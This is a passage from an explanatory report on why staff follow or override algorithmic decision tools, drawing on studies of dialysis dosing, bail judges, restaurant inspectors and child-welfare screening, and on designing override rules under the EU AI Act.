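Preti's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare Organizations*, made such a comparison on a large scale. Patients on dialysis often have anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood. Doctors treat it with drugs that stimulate red blood cell production. Severe anaemia causes fatigue and can lead to heart problems, but raising haemoglobin too far increases the risk of death. International guidelines from 2012 set a target of 10 to 12 grams per decilitre. They advise giving these drugs to patients below that range and strongly advise against using them to keep anyone above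 13. Within the range, doctors have to use their judgement.

The tool uses a neural network trained on more than 900,000 prescriptions to predict how a patient's haemoglobin would respond to different doses. A second component then recommends the dose with the best score. The recommendation appears in the patient's record when the monthly blood results arrive, and the doctor can accept, reject or ignore it.

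Preti and three co-researchers analysed 584,379 recommendations to 1,066 doctors at 170 clinics in eight countries. The doctors accepted 55.3 percent, rejected 41.4 percent and ignored the rest.

To see where the differences lay, the researchers used variance decomposition. Variance measures how spread out a set of results is, and decomposing it means estimating how much of the spread lies between clinics, how much between doctors, and so on. Imagine two clinics with two doctors each. If both doctors at one clinic accept 80 percent of recommendations and both doctors at the other accept 30 percent, all the variance lies between clinics. If each clinic has one doctor who accepts 80 percent and one who accepts 30 percent, the clinics are identical and all the variance lies between doctors. Real data are a mixture, and a statistical model estimates the shares:

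| Source of the differences in acceptance | Number in the study | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 170 | 20.3% |
| Patients | 26,814 | 16.4% |
| Countries | 8 | 9.6% |
| Doctors | 1,066 | 9.1% |
| Everything else | – | 44.7% |

"Everything else" includes whatever changes from month to month for the same patient and doctor, such as the blood results. The figure for countries is very uncertain because there were only eight.

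To express these shares as acceptance rates, suppose a typical clinic accepts 55 percent of recommendations. The model's estimates imply that a clinic one standard deviation above it would accept about 81 percent, and one a standard deviation below it about 26 percent. The same calculation for doctors gives about 73 and 35 percent. Individual doctors differ, but the clinic where a doctor works predicts acceptance better than the doctor's identity does.

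### Guidelines and the previous dose

Preti treated the guidelines as the profession's written norms and expected doctors to accept recommendations that agreed with them. The baseline for comparison was a recommendation to give the drug to a patient within the target range. Relative to that baseline, doctors were 23 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation to withhold the drug from a patient above the range, as the guidelines advise. They were 37 points less likely to accept a recommendation to withhold it from a patient below the range, which goes against the guidelines, though the tool made this recommendation only 222 times. Both figures are adjusted for lasting differences between patients, doctors and clinics.

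Preti suggests that agreement matters because a doctor who follows the guidelines can point to them if the patient comes to harm. But the guidelines also rest on medical evidence, so a doctor with no fear of blame would still want to withhold the drug from a patient who already had too much haemoglobin. The pattern also isn't entirely consistent. When the tool recommended giving the drug to patients above the range, which also went against the guidelines, doctors accepted its advice about as often as in the comparison case.

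The previous dose mattered even more consistently. Doctors were 30 points more likely to accept a recommendation that left the dose unchanged than one that altered it. Preti calls this inertia but concedes that it may partly be reasonable caution. The tool may not have influenced some of these acceptances, because a doctor who had already decided to repeat last month's dose would accept a recommendation to do so.

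Where the guidelines left room for judgement, the doctors' preference for an unchanged dose depended on whether the patient was within the target range. They were 41 percentage points less likely to accept an increase than an unchanged dose if the patient was within the range, but only about 8 points less likely if the patient was below it.

### Why the clinic differences are not proof of local norms

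The 20.3 percent is what we would expect if doctors picked up habits from their colleagues. Preti attributes it to the organisational environment, decision-making culture and local protocols. But doctors at one clinic may also share a medical director, a drug budget and similar patients. Preti calculated the shares before taking haemoglobin levels into account, so a clinic with many patients above the target range could have a high acceptance rate simply because doctors nearly everywhere accept the tool's advice for such patients. Clinics may also hire doctors who already think alike.

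The data have gaps too. The researchers started with 1,588,330 records and kept 37 percent of them. The largest cut removed every doctor identifier with more than 200 recommendations in a month, since several people were probably sharing it. This took out 780,025 records, 55 percent of those left by then. The cut was sensible, but clinics where doctors share a login may well have different habits from the others. Any shared logins that remained would have blended several doctors into one, making doctors look more alike than they are.

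The company that developed the tool also runs the clinics and maintains the database, and its representatives helped decide which records to exclude. An outsider cannot easily check those choices. That doesn't show that anyone skewed the results, and a low acceptance rate does little to promote the tool. The records also begin only when the tool arrived, so we can't tell from them whether the same clinics already prescribed differently.

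### Regretting a choice that colleagues would not have made

An experiment can get round some of these problems because the researcher decides what the norm is. In *Would I regret being different?*, 245 people in Britain imagined being new at a consulting firm and having to write a market analysis. They read that their colleagues, or their superior, usually asked a senior analyst for help with such projects or usually used an AI tool. They then read which of the two they themselves had chosen, and that the client was disappointed. Finally, they rated their regret on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging over colleagues and superiors gives these results:

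| What the new employee did | Others usually ask an analyst | Others usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |
| Used the AI tool | 4.32 | 3.90 |

Using AI came with extra regret, but less of it when using AI was normal. The table shows that, in this story, people who used AI regretted it 0.4 points more when others would have asked an analyst, but people who asked the analyst regretted it hardly any more when others would have used AI. The average effect of breaking a norm obscures this difference.

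Earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu (2022) found a stronger effect of norms. When using an algorithm was normal, participants even came to prefer it. The stakes may explain the difference, since these experiments involved medical decisions and sports predictions.

Both sets of results concern whom people consult, which is a different decision from whether to override a score. The British participants also didn't choose for themselves. They reported how they would feel about a choice the researchers had made for them, which always turned out badly. The researchers deliberately described only what other people did, not what those people approved of. A bank could adapt the story to its own tool and describe both behaviour and approval, for example by adding that the branch manager had praised somebody for an override.

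### Looking less competent for using AI

Studies of approval mostly find that people think less of colleagues who use AI. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) report four experiments with 4,439 people. People who used AI at work expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and others did judge AI users this way. This prejudice may depend on whether the evaluator uses AI. In a hiring task from the same researchers' *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), evaluators who didn't use AI hired fewer people who did.

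Doctors judge each other in much the same way. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, read about a doctor choosing a new drug for a patient with diabetes. They rated the doctor's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 when the story didn't mention AI, 4.99 when the doctor used generative AI to check a decision, and 3.79 when the doctor relied mainly on the AI. Yet they considered generative AI useful for making accurate assessments. The clinicians were volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000, so they may not be typical.

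The penalty can appear even when the work is identical. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, report that reviewers of the same code rated the engineer's competence 9 percent lower when they believed AI had helped write it. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. Members of the public seem to mind less than fellow professionals. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor's competence at 3.85 when the description didn't mention AI and 3.58 when it said the doctor used AI for treatment decisions. These ratings are only roughly comparable with the clinicians' because the questions were different.

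*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) cites research by the software company Atlassian in which employees were less willing to recommend a colleague who disclosed using AI, though the effect depended on the organisation's culture. Employers that set targets for AI use may therefore be rewarding something that many of their staff look down on.

These studies measure opinions, and people might follow a tool regardless of what others think. Almog (2025) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* by hiring 450 American freelancers to sort images with AI recommendations, and promised 30 percent of them a second job at double the pay. A human-resources specialist would rate the workers. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

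Workers in the first group switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 percent of cases. When the specialist could see workers' switches, that fell to 26.2 percent, and accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. Workers became more reluctant to follow the tool but no better at choosing when to switch. This happened even though they knew the specialist had been told to look for whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their good track record made no difference.

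Their fear had some basis. Almog later had workers rate each other, with each rater's pay depending on a partner's accuracy. The raters marked a person down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer.

Staff at the recruiting firm described earlier felt the opposite pressure, to follow the AI, because they felt they had to defend any departure from its recommendation. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume they know whether a visible record of each person's choices makes people follow a tool more or less. That is another reason for the bank to show managers only branch totals.

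### Adopted by managers and ignored by staff

Managers may promote a tool that their staff avoid. Sociologists call this gap between official policy and daily work decoupling. Stanford sociologist Angèle Christin found it in workplaces as different as newsrooms and criminal courts, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). Christin observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015, and from 2015 studied three criminal courts in the United States and one in France.

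Editors had software installed on every employee's computer to show how many people were reading each article, and they encouraged writers to check it. Writers at some of the newsrooms didn't use it, and a few avoided it on principle. One said looking at the figures was stressful. In the courts, managers spoke of modern, data-driven justice, but many judges and prosecutors didn't use the risk scores. A former prosecutor told Christin, "I'd prefer to look at actual behaviors."

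Counting installations would have shown complete adoption in those newsrooms. An evaluator can find decoupling by interviewing managers and staff separately and then watching whether anybody opens the tool. Some resistance is harder to see. Brayne and Christin, who studied police as well as courts, describe staff dragging their feet and obscuring data, which they trace to fears of losing skills and of closer surveillance by managers. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) reviews earlier research and notes that court officers also sometimes adjust the information they enter until a risk score matches their own opinion. The log would then show them agreeing with the tool.

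Esthappan interviewed 27 judges at four American courts and found another way that judges can appear to follow a score. They brought up risk scores selectively, to justify stricter conditions that also helped them cope with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. If a judge decides first and cites the score afterwards, the score has influenced the explanation but perhaps not the decision. This may help reconcile Christin's account with a national survey that Esthappan cites. In that survey, 79 percent of judges said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendations, but a judge can match a recommendation without relying on it.

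Judges may also regard independence as part of the job. Schwarting and Ulbricht link judges' practice of keeping the score out of their legal reasoning to the autonomy the legal system gives them. If so, the profession's written standards support ignoring the tool, and a memo from court administrators is unlikely to change much.

### An airline that overruled a correct forecast

Norms can lead people to override a tool that works as its designers intended. *In Artificial Intelligence (AI) We (Dis)Trust?* studies three departments of a European airline through 21 interviews and 48 hours of observation. One of the researchers used to work at the airline.

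The analysts who set ticket prices at first treated their new pricing tool as an adviser. They had always kept fares close to the competitor's on a route the airline shared with a low-cost carrier. The tool kept recommending higher fares, so they tried them, and the flights still filled up. The head of the department came to see their caution as "an unwritten rule" with little data behind it. After similar results on other routes, the department let the tool set prices there by itself, and the head wanted "as little intervention in the system as possible."

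Then a train accident left some travellers with no way to get home except by flying. Demand for flights jumped and the tool raised fares, as it was supposed to. The analysts stopped it because they thought profiting from the accident would be irresponsible and would damage the airline's reputation, though they did not doubt the tool's forecast. They later revised its rules and thresholds.

This was under-reliance if the airline's only aim was revenue, but not if it also cared about treating stranded passengers decently. An evaluator has to settle with the organisation what counts as a right output before counting overrides.

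The researchers conclude that staff can trust and distrust a tool at once, depending on which of the organisation's expectations is involved. The analysts kept relying on the tool for ordinary pricing while watching for emergencies. Senior staff also taught juniors to question its recommendations before approving them. The department's norm had changed from leaving the tool alone to challenging it when there was a reason.

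### When the tool simply fits the case badly

The airline's other two departments support a simpler explanation of resistance. Customer data analysts used AI to sort customers into 11 groups for a marketing campaign, but even they couldn't say what some of the groups represented. The marketing staff ignored the results because they had no use for them. The analysts solved the problem by asking the marketing staff what they needed and starting again.

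In the cargo department, a tool predicted how much freight each flight could carry. It once forecast room for 450 kilograms, but a cautious manager sent only 350 and even that didn't fit. The tool had no information about how the load-control office made decisions or how skilfully the ground crew packed the hold. An officer who distrusted it after that was learning from experience, and changing the office culture would not have improved its forecasts.

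On this view, much of what looks like resistance is competent work. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration* describes research in Danish hospitals, where clinicians paused, double-checked outputs or formed their own opinion of a scan before looking at the AI's. The researchers regard this as adaptation by people who remain responsible for the diagnosis, though observers often took it for hesitation. The researchers give no accuracy figures, so readers cannot tell how often the extra checks caught a mistake.

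The same doubt hangs over the dialysis study. A clinic that rejects most recommendations may have a culture of distrust, or it may have patients for whom the tool works badly. Several checks can help to separate the two:

| Check | If local norms are the cause | If poor fit is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at both sites decide the same set of cases | The sites still differ | Most of the difference disappears |
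| Somebody moves to another site and sees similar cases | Their overrides become more like their new colleagues' | Their overrides stay much the same |
| Staff make some decisions that no colleague or manager will see | They follow the tool more or less than before | They follow it about as often as before |
| Experts review overrides without knowing who made them | Many overrides were mistakes | Most overrides were right, and they cluster in certain kinds of case |
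| Engineers add information that the tool was missing | Little changes | Overrides become rarer |

Almog's experiment is a version of the third check. The images and the AI were the same for everyone, so poor fit cannot explain why visibility changed what the workers did. The dialysis records might allow the second check, since some patients and perhaps some doctors appear at more than one clinic. If a doctor accepted 70 percent of recommendations at one clinic and 40 percent at another, for patients with similar blood results, that would be much better evidence of local influence than the 20.3 percent figure.

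None of the checks is decisive alone. A doctor who moves may change because the new clinic has a different written protocol, which the evaluator can check by reading the protocol. Experts may share the profession's habits and approve of an override because they would have made the same one. Both explanations can also be true of the same place at different times. Suppose the cargo tool's forecasts improve after the data scientists add the missing information, but officers keep sending less freight than it recommends because that is what they taught each new recruit to do. The habit began as a sensible response to a bad tool and is now a norm. Showing the officers last month's forecasts beside the weights the crews loaded would let them check whether the tool has improved and give them a reason to change the habit.

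## Setting override rights and a route for challenge

Once evaluators know why staff follow or challenge a tool, the organisation can change its rules. Letting staff override more freely can add more errors than it removes, even if they have been letting wrong outputs through. Ward A, the imaginary ward where staff overrode too much, is an example. Field studies of restaurant inspectors and bail judges suggest that freer overriding can go wrong in practice too.

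### Inspectors who preferred their own lists

In early 2016 an American city's inspections department tried two algorithms for predicting which restaurants would have health violations. One averaged the violations found at each restaurant's past inspections. The other was a machine-learning model that also used data from the review site Yelp. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) reports the results, and an earlier draft gives more detailed figures.

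Every two weeks, inspectors listed the restaurants they intended to visit. The city added restaurants that ranked highly under either algorithm, shuffled the combined list and asked the inspectors to work down it. The inspectors knew the city's data team had added some restaurants, but not that an algorithm had picked them.

Each violation counted for one, two or five points, depending on how serious it was. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points, and those that only one of the algorithms had ranked highly averaged about five points more. The simple average did about as well as the machine-learning model, though the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

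The inspectors got to only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, so they had to choose which to visit. They visited 58 percent of the restaurants that they alone had ranked in the top 20, but less than 30 percent of those that only one of the algorithms had ranked there. As a result, they missed most of the possible gain.

When the city asked inspectors why, their most common answer was that the algorithms ignored distance. But a restaurant chosen by an algorithm was often closer than the one the inspector visited next. The restaurants inspectors chose were not significantly more overdue for inspection either. Inspectors may have relied on rules of thumb, such as assuming that older businesses are dirtier. The restaurants they prioritised had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the algorithms' choices.

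Nobody knows how clean the skipped restaurants were, so the gain from following the algorithms could have been smaller than these figures imply. Inspections also had legitimate aims besides finding violations. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019), an early version that names the city as Boston, reports that both algorithms were more likely than the inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine. A city might have good reasons not to concentrate its inspections on them. Kim and colleagues conclude that the inspectors were partly pursuing other aims but did not do substantially better on them overall.

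### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates how overrides affected outcomes in 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores, one for missing court and one for being arrested again, and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

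A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both are equally good at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

Δ = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those released miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest scores, 12 would have. The rates are 17.5 and 15 percent, so Δ is 2.5 percentage points and the judge's overrides made the results worse.

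The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody could observe what those people would have done if released. But defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers used the misconduct rates under those judges to estimate what would have happened if all low-scoring defendants had gone free.

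On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 percent) higher than the algorithm's. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10 percent beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. They then detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in their results. They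 were much more likely than the skilled judges to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups were similar in age, politics and experience on the bench.

These results depend on an extrapolation and on the assumption that only misconduct matters. That assumption is more reasonable here than in most workplaces, because the law allowed these judges to consider nothing else. The judges also had little chance to learn anything useful for themselves, because they usually decided from the report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

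### Child-welfare staff who caught wrong scores

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, took calls about possible abuse or neglect and decided which ones the county should investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most cases a score from 1 to 20. If it scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the case was labelled a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

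The county later discovered that a fault had given the tool some wrong data, often zeros in place of real values. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen, using the fault as an accidental planted-error test.

Staff dropped 34 percent of all cases labelled mandatory and 43 percent of those labelled wrongly, which is only a modest difference. If a wrong label counts as a wrong output, H (the share of wrong outputs overridden) was 43 percent and F (the share of right outputs overridden) was somewhat under 34 percent. But some of the overrides counted in F were probably sensible, because an investigation could be unnecessary even when the label was correct, for example if the county had recently done one.

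Staff did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 percent of the underestimated ones for investigation, compared with around 30 percent of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the underestimated cases, compared with 15 percent in the others, which suggests that staff had noticed real problems.

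De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test whether staff and tool together did better than a correctly working tool alone, so their results don't contradict the bail study. Staff could also catch the tool's errors because they had heard the call and could look up the family's real history, which the tool was getting wrong. They had learned to do the job before the tool arrived, and staff hired later might not have done as well. The bail judges had a much harder task, because they had to improve on a prediction using mostly the same report.

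The freedom to override therefore seems most useful to people who have relevant information that the tool lacks and can tell it apart from a hunch. Making people less reluctant to override raises F as well as H, so any choice below that does this usually needs to be combined with something that improves their judgement.

### Who may override

It would be hard to give override rights only to the best 10 percent of judges in the bail study. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of judges who beat the algorithm much better than they could identify which ones did, even with at least a hundred cases for each judge. A bank with a few dozen overrides per officer would find it even harder to identify its best officers, and might end up giving override rights to those who had just been lucky.

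It is easier to restrict overrides by the kind of case. A bank could let any officer override a score when the income data is out of date or a flood has closed the business, but require a second opinion when the officer only has a bad feeling about the applicant. The organisation can learn which kinds of case to restrict by having experts review past overrides.

A restriction like this can still produce one-sided overrides. In the bail study, pretrial officers could recommend an override in specific situations if a supervisor approved. They did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. Fear of visible mistakes may explain this too, so the rules should list grounds for overriding in both directions.

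Even where override rights are limited, anyone who sees immediate danger should probably be able to pause the action, provided someone competent then quickly decides whether to proceed. The nurse at St. Rose paused the action by refusing to give the fluids.

### Whether people must also give reasons for following

Most organisations that ask for reasons ask only when somebody overrides the tool. This makes following it easier, even for someone who thinks it is wrong. How much easier depends on how much they would have to write to override it. In Kentucky a judge could satisfy the requirement with two words, while the imaginary bank's officers have to write for twenty minutes.

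Asking staff for a short reason whether they follow or override the tool would make the two choices more equal, and could take about the same time overall. If staff override 92 of 1,000 outputs and spend twenty minutes justifying each override, they spend about 31 hours. Spending two minutes on each of the 1,000 decisions would take about 33 hours. But people may soon paste "agree with score" into every file. Asking for reasons in a random tenth of the cases where they followed the tool would require much less time, and people might take it more seriously.

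The experiment in which students had to justify the accuracy of their decisions, whether or not they agreed with the aid, offers some support for asking people for reasons both when they follow a tool and when they override it. None of the three field studies above compared different rules about reasons, so the best wording is a matter of judgement. "What do you know about this case that the tool doesn't?" is probably better than "Why did you override?" A judge could answer the first question by citing a defendant's place in a treatment programme, but not by citing a violent crime that somebody else committed last week.

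This question could also silence people whose knowledge is hard to put into words. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before being able to say how. The form could let the nurse record a worry without giving a reason. Doing so would bring a second person to the bedside but would not by itself change the treatment.

### A second reader

A second person can remove many needless overrides. In ward A, for example, staff override 80 percent of the tool's wrong outputs and 20 percent of its right ones. Suppose two staff members with those rates independently judge each of 1,000 outputs, 900 of which are right.

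| Rule | Wrong outputs overridden, of 100 | Right outputs overridden, of 900 | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the tool | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One person decides | 80 | 180 | 200 |
| Override if either person wants to | 96 | 324 | 328 |
| Override only if both want to | 64 | 36 | 72 |

When both people must agree to an override, the freedom to override becomes useful instead of harmful, even though neither person is any better at the job. The second person needs to review only the 260 cases that the first wanted to override.

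The calculation depends on the two judgements being independent. If the second person sees the first one's decision, or both rely on the same misleading clue, they will tend to make the same mistakes and the gain will shrink. The reanalysis of 41,000 judgements described earlier also supported adding a second person, but it was a calculation from existing data and doesn't show how busy staff would behave.

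When following a wrong output would be much worse than rejecting a right one, the rule should be reversed so that one objection is enough. The European Union's AI Act does this for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It generally bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. By the same arithmetic, two people with ward A's rates would let through 4 percent of false matches but reject 36 percent of true ones.

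### A named person and a time limit

A usable rule for challenging a tool names a role that somebody fills on every shift, sets a time limit, and states what happens when the limit passes. "Raise concerns with a senior colleague" is too vague to be much use, because it doesn't specify which colleague or what happens if they are busy. The limit might be a working day for a loan, or ten minutes for a sepsis alert, after which the call goes to a second doctor.

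The easiest part of a challenge process to forget is what happens to a disputed output before anyone answers the challenge. If the output takes effect by default, a busy manager can defeat every challenge by doing nothing. If it is suspended, a patient may go without urgent treatment. The organisation has to decide which default is less dangerous for each kind of output.

The route for challenge also has to allow for the workload. If staff doubt 26 percent of outputs, as in ward A, a unit with 50 alerts a day will produce 13 calls a day. A senior doctor who can't take that many will start to discourage them, even if the policy allows them.

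Requiring approval doesn't necessarily stop people from overriding a tool. In Allegheny County, staff dropped a third of the "mandatory" cases, though each needed a supervisor's approval. The figures cover only the overrides that went through, so they don't show how many requests supervisors refused or how many requests staff decided not to make. An evaluator should count refusals too, to see whether the approval step merely delays overrides or prevents them.

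### Protection from discipline

A promise not to punish "reasonable" overrides would leave staff unsure what counts, much like the UC Davis policy. The organisation can instead define a good-faith challenge by facts recorded before anyone knows the outcome. For example, it could require that the person gave an honest reason based on the case, used the agreed route and did not ignore an order to stop. Someone who meets these conditions but turns out to be wrong might need more training, but would not face discipline.

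American aviation has a similar arrangement. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a scheme run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty from the regulator, though the scheme does not cover accidents or crimes.

An employer can control its own reviews, but it can't promise that a patient won't sue or that a licensing board won't investigate, and following the tool may still look safer in court. If the bank reviewed bad loans in the same way whether the officer had followed or overridden the tool, it would remove much of the pressure to follow. Doing so would also encourage some mistaken overrides, so protection works best with a second reader, and training people to speak up is a poor substitute for either.

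### Telling people how their overrides turned out

The experiments with feedback described earlier give some reason to tell people how their overrides turned out. A single striking case, like the ones that made some bail judges harsher, is a poor guide because it doesn't show how often such cases occur. A quarterly summary would be better. It might show an officer that 30 of the 40 borrowers whose refusals the branch overrode had repaid so far, along with results for loans where officers followed the tool. It should also note that officers can't know whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

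### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act will soon apply to some of these choices in Europe. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that could deny citizens a loan. The imaginary bank's tool scores businesses, so it might be covered only when the applicant is an individual, such as a sole trader.

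Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. These people must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" (quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar (as quoted by activeMind.legal).

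Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, tell workers before using it on them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A bank that wants to learn from its overrides needs to keep the logs longer, because most bad loans take more than six months to default.

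The four requirements are sensible, but the Act doesn't say how long an override may take, whether a manager may veto it or how many wrong outputs people should catch. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff. Suppose a bank gives its officers an override button but holds a twelve-hour review for every override that turns out badly. The bank would have trouble arguing that its officers have the necessary support, but the article doesn't explicitly rule out the review. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, similarly argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

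Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set these dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The amendment also softened employers' training duty, from ensuring that staff know enough about AI to taking measures to support their learning.

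Organisations will have to wait for detailed instructions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems has been published, and it covers quality management. An organisation can still run a planted-error test before December 2027, which would show whether its staff have the competence and authority that Article 26 will require.

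### The objection that oversight makes bad tools acceptable

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for, so the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a flawed or controversial tool by saying a person will check it, then blame that person when the tool fails. Green would require the agency to show, before adopting a tool, that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit its case to public review.

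The bail study fits the first part of this argument. Nine in ten judges made the results worse when they overrode the algorithm, so a city that cited their oversight to defend a poor algorithm would have a weak defence. Practitioners have also noticed this reliance on oversight. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," one said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

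One reply is that people do sometimes catch serious errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues use the Allegheny results to argue against full automation, since any tool may develop a fault and somebody has to be able to notice it. This doesn't really answer Green, who objects to relying on oversight without evidence that it works and does not propose removing people. But the Allegheny results do show that whether oversight works can vary between workplaces.

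*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. The person must have enough power over the system and its effects, adequate access to relevant information, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. These conditions help to sort the cases in earlier sections. The bail judges could override the tool but had little information of their own. The nurse at UC Davis had information but, by her account, lacked the power to override. The naviHealth case managers may have had both, but a target gave them an incentive that conflicted with their role. The conditions have no thresholds, so an organisation could claim to meet them as easily as it could claim to have a human in the loop.

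The European Commission's draft guidelines address one version of the problem Green describes. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they say a system can still count as high-risk when a person is involved, so a company can't escape the rules by adding a reviewer. It could still meet them with a reviewer who catches very little, because the Act sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch. Green's demand for evidence in advance would fill that gap, and an organisation can adopt it without waiting for a law. If a tool is safe only when staff catch its errors, the organisation would not buy it until a test had shown that they do.

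### Rewriting the bank's override rule

Under the imaginary bank's old rule, an officer who disagrees with a score must write a full justification, which takes twenty minutes, and get the branch manager's signature. Bad overrides lead to a twelve-hour review, and officers never hear about the good ones.

The new rule might read:

> Any officer may dispute a score by recording one fact that the tool lacks or has wrong. An experienced officer at another branch will decide the application within one working day. They will see the file and the new fact, but not the score or the first officer's opinion. If they miss that deadline, the duty manager in the credit department will decide. The bank will review bad loans the same way whether or not anyone disputed the score, and will not discipline anyone for an honest dispute that followed this rule. Each branch will receive its results every quarter.

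The expected change depends on a few guesses, which the bank should write down before it starts. Suppose the tool is right in 900 of 1,000 applications. Under the old rule, officers override 30 of the wrong scores and 27 of the right ones. Under the new rule, they dispute 65 wrong scores and 81 right ones, because a dispute takes two minutes and carries less risk. The second officer upholds 80 percent of the justified disputes and 15 percent of the mistaken ones.

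| Per 1,000 applications | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| H (wrong scores overridden) | 30% | 52% |
| F (right scores overridden) | 3% | 1.3% |
| Wrong scores followed (over-reliance) | 70 | 48 |
| Right scores overridden (under-reliance) | 27 | 12 |
| Total errors | 97 | 60 |

Both kinds of error fall, which changing the officers' reluctance alone could not achieve. But the new rule requires more reading. If the second officer spends twenty minutes on each of the 146 disputed files, the rule takes about 54 hours per 1,000 applications, including the time to record the disputes. The old justifications took 19 hours, not counting the manager's time. The bank would spend a little under an hour of extra work for each error it avoided, which is worthwhile if the error is a bad loan.

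The weakest guess is that the second officer would uphold 15 percent of mistaken disputes. An officer who sees only disputed files may start to assume that the score is wrong. If the second officer upheld 60 percent instead, total errors would be back at 97, and the bank would have gained nothing for its 54 hours. The bank can guard against this by mixing in some undisputed files. Before changing the rule, it can also put the forty past applications from its planted-error test through both steps and count how many mistaken disputes the second officer upholds.

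## Checking again after launch and judging the evaluation

Suppose the bank's new rule passes that test and all twelve branches adopt it. The result applies to the officers who took the test, the version of the tool they used and the quota they had at the time, and all of these will change.

If 30 percent of officers leave each year, about half of those who took the test will have gone after two years. Their replacements may never have judged a loan without a score, which could make them worse at spotting a wrong score. Who uses the tool can matter a great deal. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how much freedom they gave AI coding agents. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation, compared with 2.1 percent for differences between kinds of work.

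An update can make users' experience with a tool misleading. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* had learned which findings their tool often got wrong and rechecked those more carefully. That habit works until an update fixes the old errors and introduces new ones. *Is a score enough?* warns that radiologists' sense of what an AI score means will lag behind changes to the tool.

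A new target can change behaviour even if the staff and the tool stay the same, because it changes what an override costs.

### How reliance changes with use

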